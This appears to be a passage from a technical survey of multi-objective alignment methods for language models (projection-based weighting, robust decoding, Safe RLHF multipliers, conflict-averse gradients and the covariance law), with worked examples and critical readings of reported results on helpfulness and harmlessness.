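The last column shows the gap between the policy's scores and the nearest point in the target set, divided by the sum of its two components so that the two numbers add up to one. Neither number can be negative, because if the nearest point had a lower helpfulness score than the policy, raising that score to the policy's level would give a closer point that was still in the target set.

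For a smooth rule such as Nash welfare, rescaling these numbers also gives the rule's marginal weights at the nearest point. The projection therefore converts a non-linear rule into weights for a linear one.

### The loop

The method repeats four steps:

1. Measure the average scores of the policies found so far.
2. Find the nearest point in the target set. If the scores are already in the set, stop.
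3. Use the direction of the gap as the weights for a weighted sum.
4. Find the best policy for that weighted sum and add it to the collection.

With the worst-case rule and c = 0.5, average scores of (0.8, 0.2) have a gap of (0, 0.3), so the next weights are (0, 1) and the next policy is optimized only for harmlessness. If the averages are (0.3, 0.1), both scores are below 0.5, so the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5), the gap is (0.2, 0.4), and the weights are (1/3, 2/3). Harmlessness gets twice the weight because its score is twice as far below 0.5.

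The projection also works for negative averages. If the averages are (0.8, −3), the gap is (0, 3.5), so all the weight still goes to harmlessness. The loop therefore doesn't have to clip negative scores, unlike the baseline trained directly on a power mean.

We can illustrate the whole process with the front h² + (2s)² = 1 from earlier, where h is helpfulness and s is harmlessness. On this front, the lower of the two scores can be at most 0.447, so we set c to 0.447 and start with equal weights.

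| Iteration | Weights | Scores of the new policy | Average of all policies so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.894, 0.224) | (0.894, 0.224) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.500) | (0.447, 0.362) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.500) | (0.298, 0.408) |
| 4 | (0.79, 0.21) | (0.991, 0.065) | (0.471, 0.322) |
| 5 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.500) | (0.377, 0.358) |
| 6 | (0.44, 0.56) | (0.843, 0.269) | (0.455, 0.343) |
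| 7 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.500) | (0.390, 0.365) |

The individual policies swing between extremes, and several are useless on their own, but the distance from their average to the target has fallen from 0.22 to 0.10. The theoretical version of the method returns a random mixture of all the policies. With the KL penalty included, a mixture scores at least as well as the average of its members, so it is no further from the target than that average.

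### Blackwell approachability

The method is based on a theorem David Blackwell proved in 1956 about repeated games in which the payoff in each round is a list of numbers instead of one. A player wants the average payoff to approach a convex set, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell showed that this is possible if, for every straight boundary with the whole set on one side, the player can choose an action whose expected payoff lies on that same side. In each round, the player finds the point in the set nearest the current average, draws the boundary that touches the set there, and chooses the action for that boundary. Xiong and Singh cite a 2021 paper by Yu and colleagues that applied this idea to reinforcement learning with several objectives.

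Language-model training has no opponent, so the argument is shorter. Suppose some policy reaches the target set. With the gap as weights, its weighted sum is at least as high as that of the nearest point, because the whole set lies on or beyond the boundary. The policy with the highest weighted sum must therefore also lie on or beyond the boundary, so adding it to the average moves the average towards the set.

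To see how fast, let D_T be the distance between the average and the set after T iterations, and suppose no new policy's score vector is ever further than G from the current nearest point. The new average is T/(T + 1) times the old one plus 1/(T + 1) times the new vector. Expanding the squared distance to the old nearest point gives

(T + 1)² · D_{T+1}² ≤ T² · D_T² + G².

The expansion also has a term that multiplies the old gap by the new policy's position relative to the boundary. This term is never positive, because the old average and the new policy are on opposite sides, so the inequality can leave it out. Each iteration therefore adds at most G² to T² · D_T², which gives

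D_T ≤ G/√T.

Halving the guaranteed distance takes four times as many iterations. With G = 1, seven iterations guarantee a distance of at most 0.38, which is much larger than the 0.10 in the example.

The simple bound assumes that the scores are bounded, that some policy reaches the target, and that the developer measures the scores and solves each weighted sum exactly. The last condition never holds for a language model. If each new policy can fall short of the boundary by up to ε, the bound becomes G/√T + ε. Extra iterations shrink only the first term, so a biased reward model or a poorly trained policy still limits the result.

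Xiong and Singh prove that their framework has sublinear regret, meaning that its total shortfall over all rounds grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore goes to zero.

### Setting the level c

The developer has to choose c before knowing which scores are reachable. If c is too low, the loop stops early. With the worst-case rule and c = 0.3, the loop would accept a policy at (0.8, 0.3) even though the front above includes a policy whose worst score is 0.447.

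If c is too high, no policy reaches the target. The loop still heads for the reachable point nearest to the target set, because it is also an instance of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for minimising a convex function over a convex set. But the nearest point need not have the highest aggregate. On the same front, the results for the worst-case rule are:

| Level c | Nearest reachable scores | Worst score |
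|---|---|---|
| 0.447 | (0.447, 0.447) | 0.447 |
| 0.5 | (0.48, 0.44) | 0.44 |
| 1 | (0.69, 0.36) | 0.36 |

With c = 1, the method sacrifices harmlessness because both scores are below the target and helpfulness is easier to improve on this front. A developer who wants the highest aggregate has to search for the largest reachable c, for example by raising it after each success and lowering it after each failure.

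The distance also depends on the units of the scores, even for Nash welfare, whose ranking doesn't change when one objective's scores are multiplied by 10. In the earlier table, Nash welfare gave weights of (0.26, 0.74) at (0.8, 0.2). After multiplying harmlessness scores by 10 and adjusting c to match, the projection gives weights equivalent to (0.16, 0.84) in the original units. This rescaling can change the final policy unless the target is only just reachable, in which case only one point satisfies it.

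### Working without reward models

Xiong and Singh also adapt the framework to train without reward models. If DPO trains a policy πᵢ on the comparisons for objective i, the implied reward is

rᵢ(x, y) = β log(πᵢ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Zᵢ(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the best policy for a weighted sum. The projection step is harder because it needs the level of each score.

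That level comes from assuming that every objective has the same expected reward under a known base policy. The current policy and the base policy answer the same prompts, so β log Zᵢ(x) cancels when one policy's average reward is subtracted from the other's. For example, suppose β = 0.1 and log(πᵢ/π_ref) averages 8 over the current policy's responses and 3 over the base policy's. The current policy's average reward on objective i is then 0.1 × (8 − 3) = 0.5 higher than the base policy's.

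If the base policy is already very harmless but not very helpful, this assumption makes the method put too much weight on harmlessness. The implied reward is also exact only if πᵢ is the optimal policy for its objective. If DPO has not fully trained πᵢ, the implied differences in reward between responses are too small.

### Estimating weights from the objective a rater chooses

The target set requires weights, which the developer may not know. Xiong and Singh estimate them from which objective each rater chooses to give feedback on, and Shapira and colleagues describe their model of that choice as logistic. In the simplest logistic model, the probability of choosing objective i is proportional to exp(wᵢ). If a rater comments on harmlessness 60% of the time and on helpfulness 40% of the time, the weights must differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Since the weights add up to one, they are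 about 0.70 for harmlessness and 0.30 for helpfulness.

A hundred comments would give these estimates a standard error of about 0.10. The main difficulty is that the estimates also depend on an assumption about how strongly the weights influence the choice. In the simplest version, even a rater who puts all the weight on harmlessness would comment on it only 73% of the time. To fit a rater who does so 90% of the time, the developer has to multiply the weights by a constant inside the exponential. With a constant of 4, the estimates from the 60–40 split would become 0.55 and 0.45. The developer can tell from the frequencies which objective matters more to the rater, but the size of the difference depends on this constant, which the developer must choose or learn from other data.

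### Consensus and malfare

The same approach extends to several groups of people who weight the objectives differently. Each group has its own target set, but all groups accept the same reward models. In MaxMin-RLHF, each group has its own reward model. Xiong and Singh consider two goals for the developer.

The first is consensus, a policy whose average scores lie in every group's target set. The overlap of convex sets is convex, so the loop works as before with the overlap as its target. Suppose both groups use a weighted sum with c = 0.5. Group 1 gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, and group 2 reverses these weights. A policy with average scores of (0.6, 0.4) satisfies group 1, whose aggregate is 0.56, but not group 2, whose aggregate is 0.44. A policy with average scores of (0.5, 0.5) satisfies both groups because each aggregate is 0.5.

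Consensus is less useful if no policy satisfies every group. The loop then moves towards the overlap, but the distance to it doesn't show how the shortfall is divided between the groups.

The second goal is to minimise malfare, a term that Cousins introduced in the 2021 paper for an aggregate of harms rather than benefits. The harm to a group is the distance between the policy's scores and that group's target set. The developer combines these distances with a power mean whose exponent q is at least 1. A high q gives more weight to the group furthest from its target, just as a low p gives more weight to the lowest scores.

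Suppose the policy is at (0.2, 0.4). Group 1's aggregate is 0.24 and group 2's is 0.36, so both are below 0.5, group 1 by more. Each iteration projects the scores onto both target sets and combines the two gaps. If the groups count equally, the weights for the next weighted sum are (0.50, 0.50) for q = 1, (0.59, 0.41) for q = 2 and (0.67, 0.33) for q = 3. As q rises further, they approach group 1's own weights, (0.8, 0.2). The developer therefore chooses one exponent that determines how each group trades off the objectives and another, q, that determines how much priority the worst-off group gets. The fairness argument for favouring low scores applies directly only to q.

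### The practical algorithm

Running a mixture of many policies is awkward, so the practical version returns a single policy. It averages the weights from all the iterations and gives them to MOD. Xiong and Singh call this "nearly training-free", since only the single-objective policies need training. Changing p, c or the weights means running the loop again, which requires generating and scoring text but no training.

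The result is still a weighted-sum policy, so a developer who already knew its weights could have used MOD alone. Averaging the weights can work better than averaging the policies. In the seven-iteration example above, the average weights are (0.25, 0.75), close to the ideal (0.2, 0.8). The best policy for the average weights scores (0.549, 0.418), which is 0.03 from the target, whereas the average of the seven policies' scores is 0.10 away.

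This depends on the front being curved. On a nearly flat stretch, tiny errors in the weights change the average rewards a lot. In the earlier example, two actions score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), with β = 0.01 and equal reference probabilities. Average rewards of (0.6, 0.4) require a weight of 0.506 on the first objective. With a weight of 0.52, the policy chooses the second action 92% of the time, and the average rewards are (0.75, 0.25). An average of seven weights is unlikely to be accurate enough, but a mixture of the two extreme policies could easily reach the target.

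### Results on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour

Xiong and Singh tested the practical algorithm on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using Bai and colleagues' data and three existing reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The loop ran for seven iterations and used 100 samples to estimate the average scores. The table gives the distances to the target set for harmlessness and helpfulness, with equal weights and p = 0.5, as reported in the February 2025 preprint.

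| Method | Distance to the target set |
|---|---|
| Projection method | 0.015 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.078 |
| MOD | 0.103 |
| Training directly on the power mean | 1.314 |

The direct method's large distance is mainly evidence against clipping negative scores. A version that first shifted or transformed the scores might have done much better, as the log-sigmoid reward did in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

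The comparison with MOD is more informative because the projection method uses MOD to generate its text. The reduction from 0.103 to 0.015 therefore comes from better weights, not from a better way of combining policies. But the metric is the distance the projection method tries to minimise, and Xiong and Singh did not tune the weights of MOD or rewarded soups to minimise it. These results confirm that the loop can find weights for a stated target, but not that people would prefer the resulting responses.

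Tuning the baselines' weights would have taken little compute in this experiment. With two objectives, trying every weight in steps of 0.1 takes 11 settings. At 100 samples per setting, that is 1,100 responses, compared with 700 for seven iterations of the loop at 100 samples each. MOD requires no retraining for either. The loop has a larger advantage with more objectives, because the number of settings grows to 66 for three objectives and 1,001 for five, while the bound on the number of iterations depends on the number of objectives only through G.

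The distances are also small compared with the likely noise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1, an average over 100 responses has a standard error of 0.1. The difference of 0.088 between MOD and the projection method would be hard to distinguish from chance unless the final evaluation used many more responses.

On harmlessness and humour, MaxMin-RLHF reached a higher minimum score (1.146) than the projection method (1.097). It trains the whole policy on the worst-case objective, so it can correct errors that arise when MOD combines separately trained models. The projection method came close without a new training run for that objective, so it may suit a developer who wants to try several rules.

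### Finding worst-case weights during generation

The projection method uses one set of weights for every prompt. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) introduces robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), which instead chooses new weights several times within each response. RMOD generates text in short blocks and gives more weight to whichever objective looks likely to end up worst.

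A reward model can only score a finished response, so RMOD needs a value function for each objective. A value function predicts the score a partial response would receive if the reference policy completed it. Son and colleagues trained these functions by sampling complete responses, scoring them, and minimising the squared error of a network that predicts the final score from each partial response.

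At each block, RMOD treats generation as a game between the policy and an opponent who chooses the weights. The policy chooses probabilities for the next block to maximise

λ · (w₁V₁ + … + w_m V_m) − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where Vᵢ is the expected value for objective i and λ plays the role of 1/β. The opponent chooses the weights that make this as low as possible. Because the objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, the minimax theorem allows the two choices to be made in either order. If the opponent goes first, the policy's best reply is the usual exponential formula, π_ref · exp(λ · (w₁V₁ + … + w_m V_m)), rescaled to add up to one. Substituting it back leaves a problem with only the weights as unknowns:

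minimise log of the average of exp(λ · (w₁V₁(z) + … + w_m V_m(z))),

where the average is over blocks z from the reference policy. This is a convex problem with one unknown per objective, so a computer can solve it quickly. At the solution, all the objectives with positive weights have the same expected value, and any objective with a weight of zero has at least that value.

The practical algorithm samples 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens from the reference policy and predicts each block's value for every objective. It starts with equal weights on the objectives and updates them a fixed number of times. It then appends the block with the highest weighted sum of predicted values to the response and repeats the process for the next block.

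### What λ does to the weights

Suppose there are three equally likely candidate blocks:

| Block | Helpfulness value | Harmlessness value | Equally weighted sum | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Equal weights select X. At λ = 0.5, the exact worst-case weights are (0, 1), which select Z. Harmlessness has the lower average value over the three blocks, and when λ is small the policy can't move far enough from the reference policy to change that. At λ = 10, the policy can raise harmlessness more, so the worst-case weights become (0.16, 0.84). For very large λ, they approach (0.25, 0.75).

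Son and colleagues report the opposite pattern, in which a low λ gives nearly equal weights and a high λ concentrates the weight on one objective. Their experiments show the same pattern. This is probably because the practical algorithm doesn't solve the problem exactly. It begins with equal weights and makes a fixed number of updates, and a higher λ makes each update larger, so a low λ may leave the weights near their starting point. In practice, λ seems to control how far RMOD moves from an equally weighted sum towards the worst-case objective, much as p does in a power mean.

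RMOD also doesn't necessarily choose the block whose lower value is highest, which is Y in this example. Its game averages each objective's value over the possible blocks and then finds the lowest average. In the earlier example of responses that scored (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1), the worst-case weights would be equal, and RMOD would choose either (1, 0) or (0, 1). RMOD can partly correct such a choice in the next block, because the predicted values then reflect the text already written. In one of Son and colleagues' examples, RMOD concentrated its weight on truthfulness for the first two blocks and then moved some of it to safety.

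### Results for robust decoding

Son and colleagues used Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, as the reference policy. They generated responses to 1,024 test prompts from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. Reward models scored the responses, and GPT-4o also scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In the GPT-4o evaluation, a response won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower score of the reference policy's response.

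| Method | Worst-case reward | Win rate judged by GPT-4o | KL divergence | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 1.27 | 59.1% | At most 27.7 | 3.28 |
| Block decoding with equal weights | 1.12 | 57.6% | At most 28.1 | 3.14 |
| Distilled RMOD | 1.00 | 57.9% | 8.5 | 0.32 |
| Group relative policy optimization, equal weights | 0.78 | 54.6% | 336.1 | 0.32 |
| DPO, equal weights | 0.39 | 52.8% | 0.6 | 0.32 |

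The best comparison is between RMOD and block decoding with equal weights, since both use the same value functions and have similar limits on KL divergence. RMOD gets clearly higher scores from the reward models. With GPT-4o as the judge, its advantage is only 1.5 percentage points, about the same as the standard error of each win rate. Part of RMOD's higher reward may therefore come from features that raise the reward but not the win rate. The KL divergences of the two trained baselines were very different from RMOD's and from each other, so comparisons with them are weaker evidence about the choice of rule.

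One prompt asked the model what it thought was the ugliest part of its body. The response generated with equal weights scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness, while RMOD's scored 1.41 and 1.15. Both responses pointed out that a language model has no body, but RMOD's also explained why ideas of beauty are subjective and suggested where someone worried about body image could find support.

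RMOD also did better than equal weights in tests with more objectives. Son and colleagues tested five objectives on prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied instructions, after standardising the rewards: safety, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Equal weights traded safety for higher scores on the other objectives, while RMOD raised the worst score with little loss on the rest. In a test with up to ten moral values, such as autonomy and compassion, both methods did worse as the number of values grew, but RMOD stayed ahead.

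When Son and colleagues removed safety from the UltraFeedback test, the remaining objectives no longer conflicted much. RMOD still had a higher average than equal weights on all four. Better balance does not easily explain this, because equal weights select the block with the highest predicted total. The value functions may have been inaccurate, or choosing each block for its predicted total may lower the final total of the response.

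A simpler worst-case method did poorly. Son and colleagues sampled 16 complete responses, scored each with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and selected the response whose lower score was highest. Its win rate according to GPT-4o was 52.6%, compared with 57.0% for selecting by the equally weighted sum and 58.5% for selecting by helpfulness alone. The worst-case rule had reached 53.7% with only four responses, so sampling more made it slightly worse. Son and colleagues attribute this to over-optimising the harmlessness reward model, which is the weakness of worst-case rules described earlier.

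Calculating the weights in RMOD adds less than 5% to the time that block decoding takes with equal weights. But sampling and scoring 16 candidates for every block makes generation about ten times slower than running the reference policy normally. Son and colleagues sped up generation by using RMOD to respond to 16,000 prompts and training the model to imitate the responses. The distilled model is as fast as the reference policy and kept most of the improvement, as judged by GPT-4o. However, a developer who changes the objectives has to generate new responses and train the model again.

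## Adjusting the weights during training, and how the approaches compare

A developer can also keep the weighted sum but let its weights change during training. A separate rule changes the weights between updates, for example when the policy violates a safety limit or one objective stops improving. Each update still uses a linear reward, so PPO and GRPO need little modification.

### A multiplier that enforces a safety limit

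*Safe RLHF* enforces its limit on average cost by changing a weight during training. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to label an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They also had the crowdworkers rank pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The cost model learns from both the labels and the rankings, and the labels determine its zero point. Dai and colleagues assign a cost of zero to an imagined response on the border between safe and unsafe. They train the model as though raters had judged every unsafe response more harmful than this borderline response, and every safe response less harmful. A cost of 2 therefore means an 88% chance that a rater would find the response more harmful than the borderline one. Limiting cost requires this zero point, but it doesn't require helpfulness and harmlessness scores to be comparable,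 because the limit applies only to harm.

To enforce the limit, the method maximises

average helpfulness − λ · (average cost − limit),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty rate that never goes below zero. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and changing λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives the rule for λ as

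log λ increases by α · λ · (average cost − limit),

where α sets the speed. That version also divides the objective by 1 + λ, which makes it a weighted sum with weight 1/(1 + λ) on helpfulness and λ/(1 + λ) on avoiding cost.

Suppose the multiplier λ is 1, α = 0.1 and the average cost is 2 above the limit. The multiplier rises to 1.22, and the weight on avoiding cost rises from 50% to 55%. If the average cost then falls to 1 below the limit, the multiplier drops to 1.08 and the weight to 52%.

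Because the update rule includes a factor of λ, the multiplier changes slowly when λ is small. With α = 0.1 and an average cost that stays 1 above the limit, λ takes about 90 steps to climb from 0.1 to 1, but only nine more to pass 5. If a policy's cost rises above the limit after a long time well below it, the policy can therefore stay unsafe for a while before the penalty grows enough to correct it, and the penalty may then overshoot.

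If the multiplier λ settles, its final value gives the weights of an ordinary weighted sum. On the front h² + (2s)² = 1 from earlier, suppose the developer requires a harmlessness score of at least 0.4. The best policy then scores 0.6 for helpfulness and exactly 0.4 for harmlessness, and λ is 2.67, which corresponds to weights of 0.27 on helpfulness and 0.73 on harmlessness. λ is also the rate at which helpfulness falls as the required harmlessness rises, so raising the requirement by 0.01 would lower helpfulness by about 0.027.

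Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new preference data each time and adding adversarial prompts from the second round. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and less harmful, but the new data could explain much of that improvement. Better evidence for the multiplier is their report that a fixed combination of the two scores handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness less well. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of this kind, also found lower costs on adversarial prompts after Safe RLHF training.

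Later variants enforce the limit differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while generating text. The same paper also describes SafeDPO, which handles the constrained problem with supervised learning, much as DPO does for a single reward.

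### Dynamic reward weighting

Using a multiplier requires a limit, which developers often don't have. Lu and colleagues instead start from the observation that some objectives are easier to learn than others. Once a model writes clearly nearly all the time, a fixed weight on clarity keeps directing training towards clarity, even though there is little left to improve. They propose two ways to adjust the weights in response to progress.

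The first uses hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that a set of policies matches or exceeds. With two objectives this is an area. Suppose the best checkpoint so far scores (0.8, 0.4), which covers an area of 0.32 measured from (0, 0). A new checkpoint at (0.6, 0.7) extends the covered area to 0.50, so its contribution is 0.18. The method multiplies every reward in the next update by

0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(contribution),

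which is 0.77 here. The factor is 0.5 when a checkpoint adds nothing and can approach 2 when it adds a lot.

This factor multiplies the whole weighted sum, so it doesn't change the balance between objectives. It works more like a learning rate that rises when training makes progress. Under GRPO, it should have no effect on the advantages, since dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common factor.

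Lu and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Under REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, it beat fixed weights on all three objectives for two of the three sets of weights. With equal weights, it lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 78.8% and reduced clarity. Under GRPO, accuracy in one setting rose from 83.2% to 85.0%. If the factor does cancel, that gain reflects chance or a detail of the implementation, and gains of a similar size under REINFORCE may have the same causes.

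The second method does change the balance. It estimates how much training on each objective contributes to overall improvement and gives more weight to the objectives that contribute more. The estimates are based on the objectives' gradients, the directions in which the model's parameters should move to improve each objective. Lu and colleagues report better fronts than with three fixed sets of weights. Their datasets cover mathematics and database queries, so these results don't show how either method would balance helpfulness against harmlessness.

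### Updates that avoid conflicts between objectives

Other methods compute an update that improves every objective at once. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes the gradient of each objective and finds the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest length. A small enough step along this average improves every objective, unless the average is zero, in which case no small change in the parameters improves them all.

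For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the objectives' gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The shortest weighted average is (0.4, 0.8), with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. A small step in this direction improves both objectives at the same rate. The gradients alone determine the weights, so the developer cannot choose the trade-off. Each update also requires computing a separate gradient for every objective across billions of parameters.

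*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that avoids the extra gradients by using each response's advantages instead, with negative advantages set to zero. The smallest weighted average of these advantages puts all the weight on the lowest one, so PAMA reinforces a response in proportion to its lowest advantage, which is a kind of per-response worst-case rule. A response with advantages of 0.5 and 0.2 counts as 0.2, while one with advantages of 2 and −0.1 counts as zero.

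He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA reaches a point where no small change improves every objective. But their derivation omits the average over responses. They say this omission makes no difference, but it can if the weights vary between responses. Suppose three equally likely responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1), so each objective averages 0.37. Every response is below average on at least one objective, so every clipped minimum is zero and training stops. Moving probability from the third response equally to the other two would still improve both averages.

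The largest experiment trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on Bai and colleagues' prompts, with one reward for harmlessness and another for length. PAMA raised harmlessness steadily, a fixed weighted sum levelled off at a lower score, and a version of MGDA that needs less computation fluctuated. Length is a poor substitute for helpfulness, though, because a long harmless text can be useless. PAMA did badly when Lu and colleagues reimplemented it for mathematics. It solved 34% to 38% of problems with responses of over 1,900 tokens, while every fixed weighted sum solved at least 77%.

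### Conflict-averse training on helpfulness and harmlessness

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, keep the developer's weights and train without reward models. Their method, RACO, computes a DPO loss for each objective and starts from the weighted sum of the gradients. It then uses conflict-averse gradient descent to correct this sum towards the objectives that would otherwise improve least. A parameter c limits the size of the correction relative to the weighted sum.

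Suppose the directions of improvement are (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−0.6, 0.8) for harmlessness, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted direction is (0.68, 0.16), which improves helpfulness at a rate of 0.68 but worsens harmlessness at a rate of 0.28. With c = 0.5, the corrected direction is about (0.47, 0.44), which improves helpfulness at a rate of 0.47 and harmlessness at a rate of 0.07.

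The correction can favour the less important objective too strongly, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at its original weight. For example, if the weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for the other objective, and the correction would use shares of 0.3 and 0.7, the cap lowers the second share to 0.2. Helpfulness then contributes 60% of the correction instead of 30%. In tests on summaries, the cap helped most when the weights were very unequal.

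Chen and colleagues prove that if RACO converges, it converges to a point where the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero. Training on the weighted loss without the correction also stops at such points. The correction therefore keeps the weighted sum as the goal and changes only the path that training takes. Because a language model's loss has many such points, the new path may end at a different one.

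RACO was tested for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, using four 4-billion-parameter models from the Qwen and Gemma families. It was compared with a plain weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, another method without reward models. GPT-5.1 judged the responses on both qualities, giving priority to harmlessness. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53% to 77%. With equal weights, its win rates ranged from 47% to 71%, and three were below 50%. With a helpfulness weight of 0.2, three were again below 50%, and the lowest was 43%.

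RACO's advantage was therefore clearest when the developer's weights favoured helpfulness, which is when harmlessness most needed protection. When the weights already favoured harmlessness, its responses were sometimes much more helpful than the baselines' but slightly more harmful, a trade-off this judge would penalise. The reported percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 166, so each has a standard error of about 4 points, and differences of a few points mean little.

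### The covariance law

These methods assume that problems between objectives appear as slow progress or conflicting gradients. Lu and Jiang offer a different explanation for cross-objective interference, which occurs when training on a combined score improves some objectives while another gets worse. In their account, interference depends on the covariance between an objective's reward and the combined score. This covariance is positive when responses that are above average on one tend to be above average on the other.

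Consider an idealised training step that multiplies the probability of each response by exp(ηs), where s is its combined score and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities. The new average of objective m's reward is

average of r_m · exp(ηs), divided by the average of exp(ηs),

where both averages use the old policy. For small η, exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs. Substituting this and ignoring terms in η² gives

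change in the average of r_m ≈ η · (average of r_m · s − average of r_m × average of s).

The expression in brackets is the covariance of r_m and s. To first order, an objective improves if the covariance of its reward with the combined score, averaged over prompts, is positive, and gets worse if it is negative. Lu and Jiang call this the covariance law. They also show that it still holds with the clipping in PPO and GRPO, which limits how much one update can change a response's probability, as long as clipping removes little of the update.

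For a weighted sum, the covariance between one objective's reward and the sum is that objective's weight times its reward's variance, plus each other objective's weight times the covariance between its reward and the first objective's. The variance term always pushes the first objective's reward upwards, so that reward falls only if the other objectives favour different responses strongly enough to outweigh this term.

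Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a prompt that has two likely responses. Say one is a correct but long and unclear solution, which scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for both brevity and clarity. The other is a short, clear and wrong one, with the opposite scores. With equal weights, the correct response has a combined score of 0.33 and the wrong one 0.67. If the wrong response starts with probability 0.2, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is

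0.2 × 0.8 × (1 − 0) × (0.33 − 0.67) = −0.053.

With η = 0.5, the law predicts that accuracy will fall by 0.027 in one step, and the exact fall is 0.028. The policy's preference for the wrong response grows at every step, and after 20 steps accuracy has dropped from 80% to 12.5%.

The law applies to any combined score, including a non-linear one. If every 0 in the example becomes 0.1, equally weighted Nash welfare gives the correct response 0.22 and the wrong one 0.46, so accuracy still falls. The worst-case rule gives both responses 0.1, so it neither raises nor lowers accuracy. A weighted sum solves the problem if accuracy has more than half the weight.

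### Nine algorithms on six datasets

Lu and Jiang compared nine algorithms in what they describe as the first systematic study of its kind for language models. They used six datasets: MATH-500 and GSM8K for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, MBPP for programming, PKU-SafeRLHF for safety and XSum for summarising news. Four of their models had 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and five had 7 to 8 billion. All rewards ranged from 0 to 1.

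On MATH-500, the three rewards were for a correct answer, for visible steps and a marked final answer (clarity), and for a response shorter than the average of all responses generated so far in training (conciseness). The conciseness reward makes interference more likely, because the standard gets stricter as the responses get shorter. A model trained on conciseness alone ended up writing responses of two tokens.

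Lu and Jiang count a run as showing interference when one objective falls from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its observed range, while another objective improves. They ran the nine algorithms and their own method, COVER, on three small models. Of these 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the weighted sum showed interference, and most of the other algorithms improved all three objectives. When they repeated the experiment with GRPO, 21 of the 30 runs showed interference, all but one on the Qwen2.5 models.

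The model therefore mattered more than the algorithm. Results were similar on larger models, although Lu and Jiang did not run all nine algorithms on them. Accuracy fell from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 74% to 51% on Ministral-8B, but rose from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B-Base.

Training on several objectives caused most of the loss in accuracy. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base trained on accuracy alone, it fell 0.059 from its peak and ended at 0.535. With the equally weighted sum, it fell 0.141 and ended at 0.359.

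The objectives' gradients rarely pointed in opposite directions, so methods designed to resolve such conflicts had little to correct. MGDA's accuracy on this model fell 0.42 from its peak, the largest drop of any method. Gradient-based dynamic reward weighting ended at 0.361 over three runs, almost the same as the fixed weighted sum.

The covariance law predicted some of the declines. On IFEval, helpfulness had negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of training prompts, a far higher share than for the other objectives, and it ended below its starting value. But on MATH-500, accuracy had negative covariance with the combined score on fewer than 1% of prompts and still fell from 0.50 to 0.36.

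Lu and Jiang say this mismatch arises because the law describes only a single step. This explanation seems incomplete, because they measured covariance throughout training, and positive covariance at each step should have kept accuracy rising. Real updates also differ from the idealised step, since changing the model's parameters for one prompt affects its answers to others. Overfitting may also have contributed, because the training set had only 300 problems and the model saw each one dozens of times. Accuracy on new problems could therefore fall while the training reward did not.

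To explain why models differ, Lu and Jiang derive conditions under which training makes steady progress towards the highest combined score. One condition is that the model already gives the best response a reasonable probability. A model that almost never writes a correct, short and clear solution gets little training signal towards it, and may learn to write a short, clear and wrong one instead. Lu and Jiang could not measure the other quantities in the theory for real models, so this remains a possible explanation.

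### Raising a weight when covariance is low

COVER uses the covariance law to adjust a weighted sum. After each update, it estimates how strongly each objective's reward varies with the advantages that drove the update, and keeps a running average of each estimate. If an objective's average is below its target, the logarithm of its weight rises by 0.05 times the shortfall. Otherwise the weight stays the same. For example, if accuracy stays 0.1 below its target for 100 steps, its share of the total weight rises from 33% to 45%.

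In the main comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation and the Lagrangian method, which adjusts multipliers as Safe RLHF does, both reached a final accuracy of 0.44, 0.02 above COVER, but produced much longer responses. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, COVER had the highest final accuracy, 0.65, and fell 0.04 from its peak, compared with 0.20 for the weighted sum.

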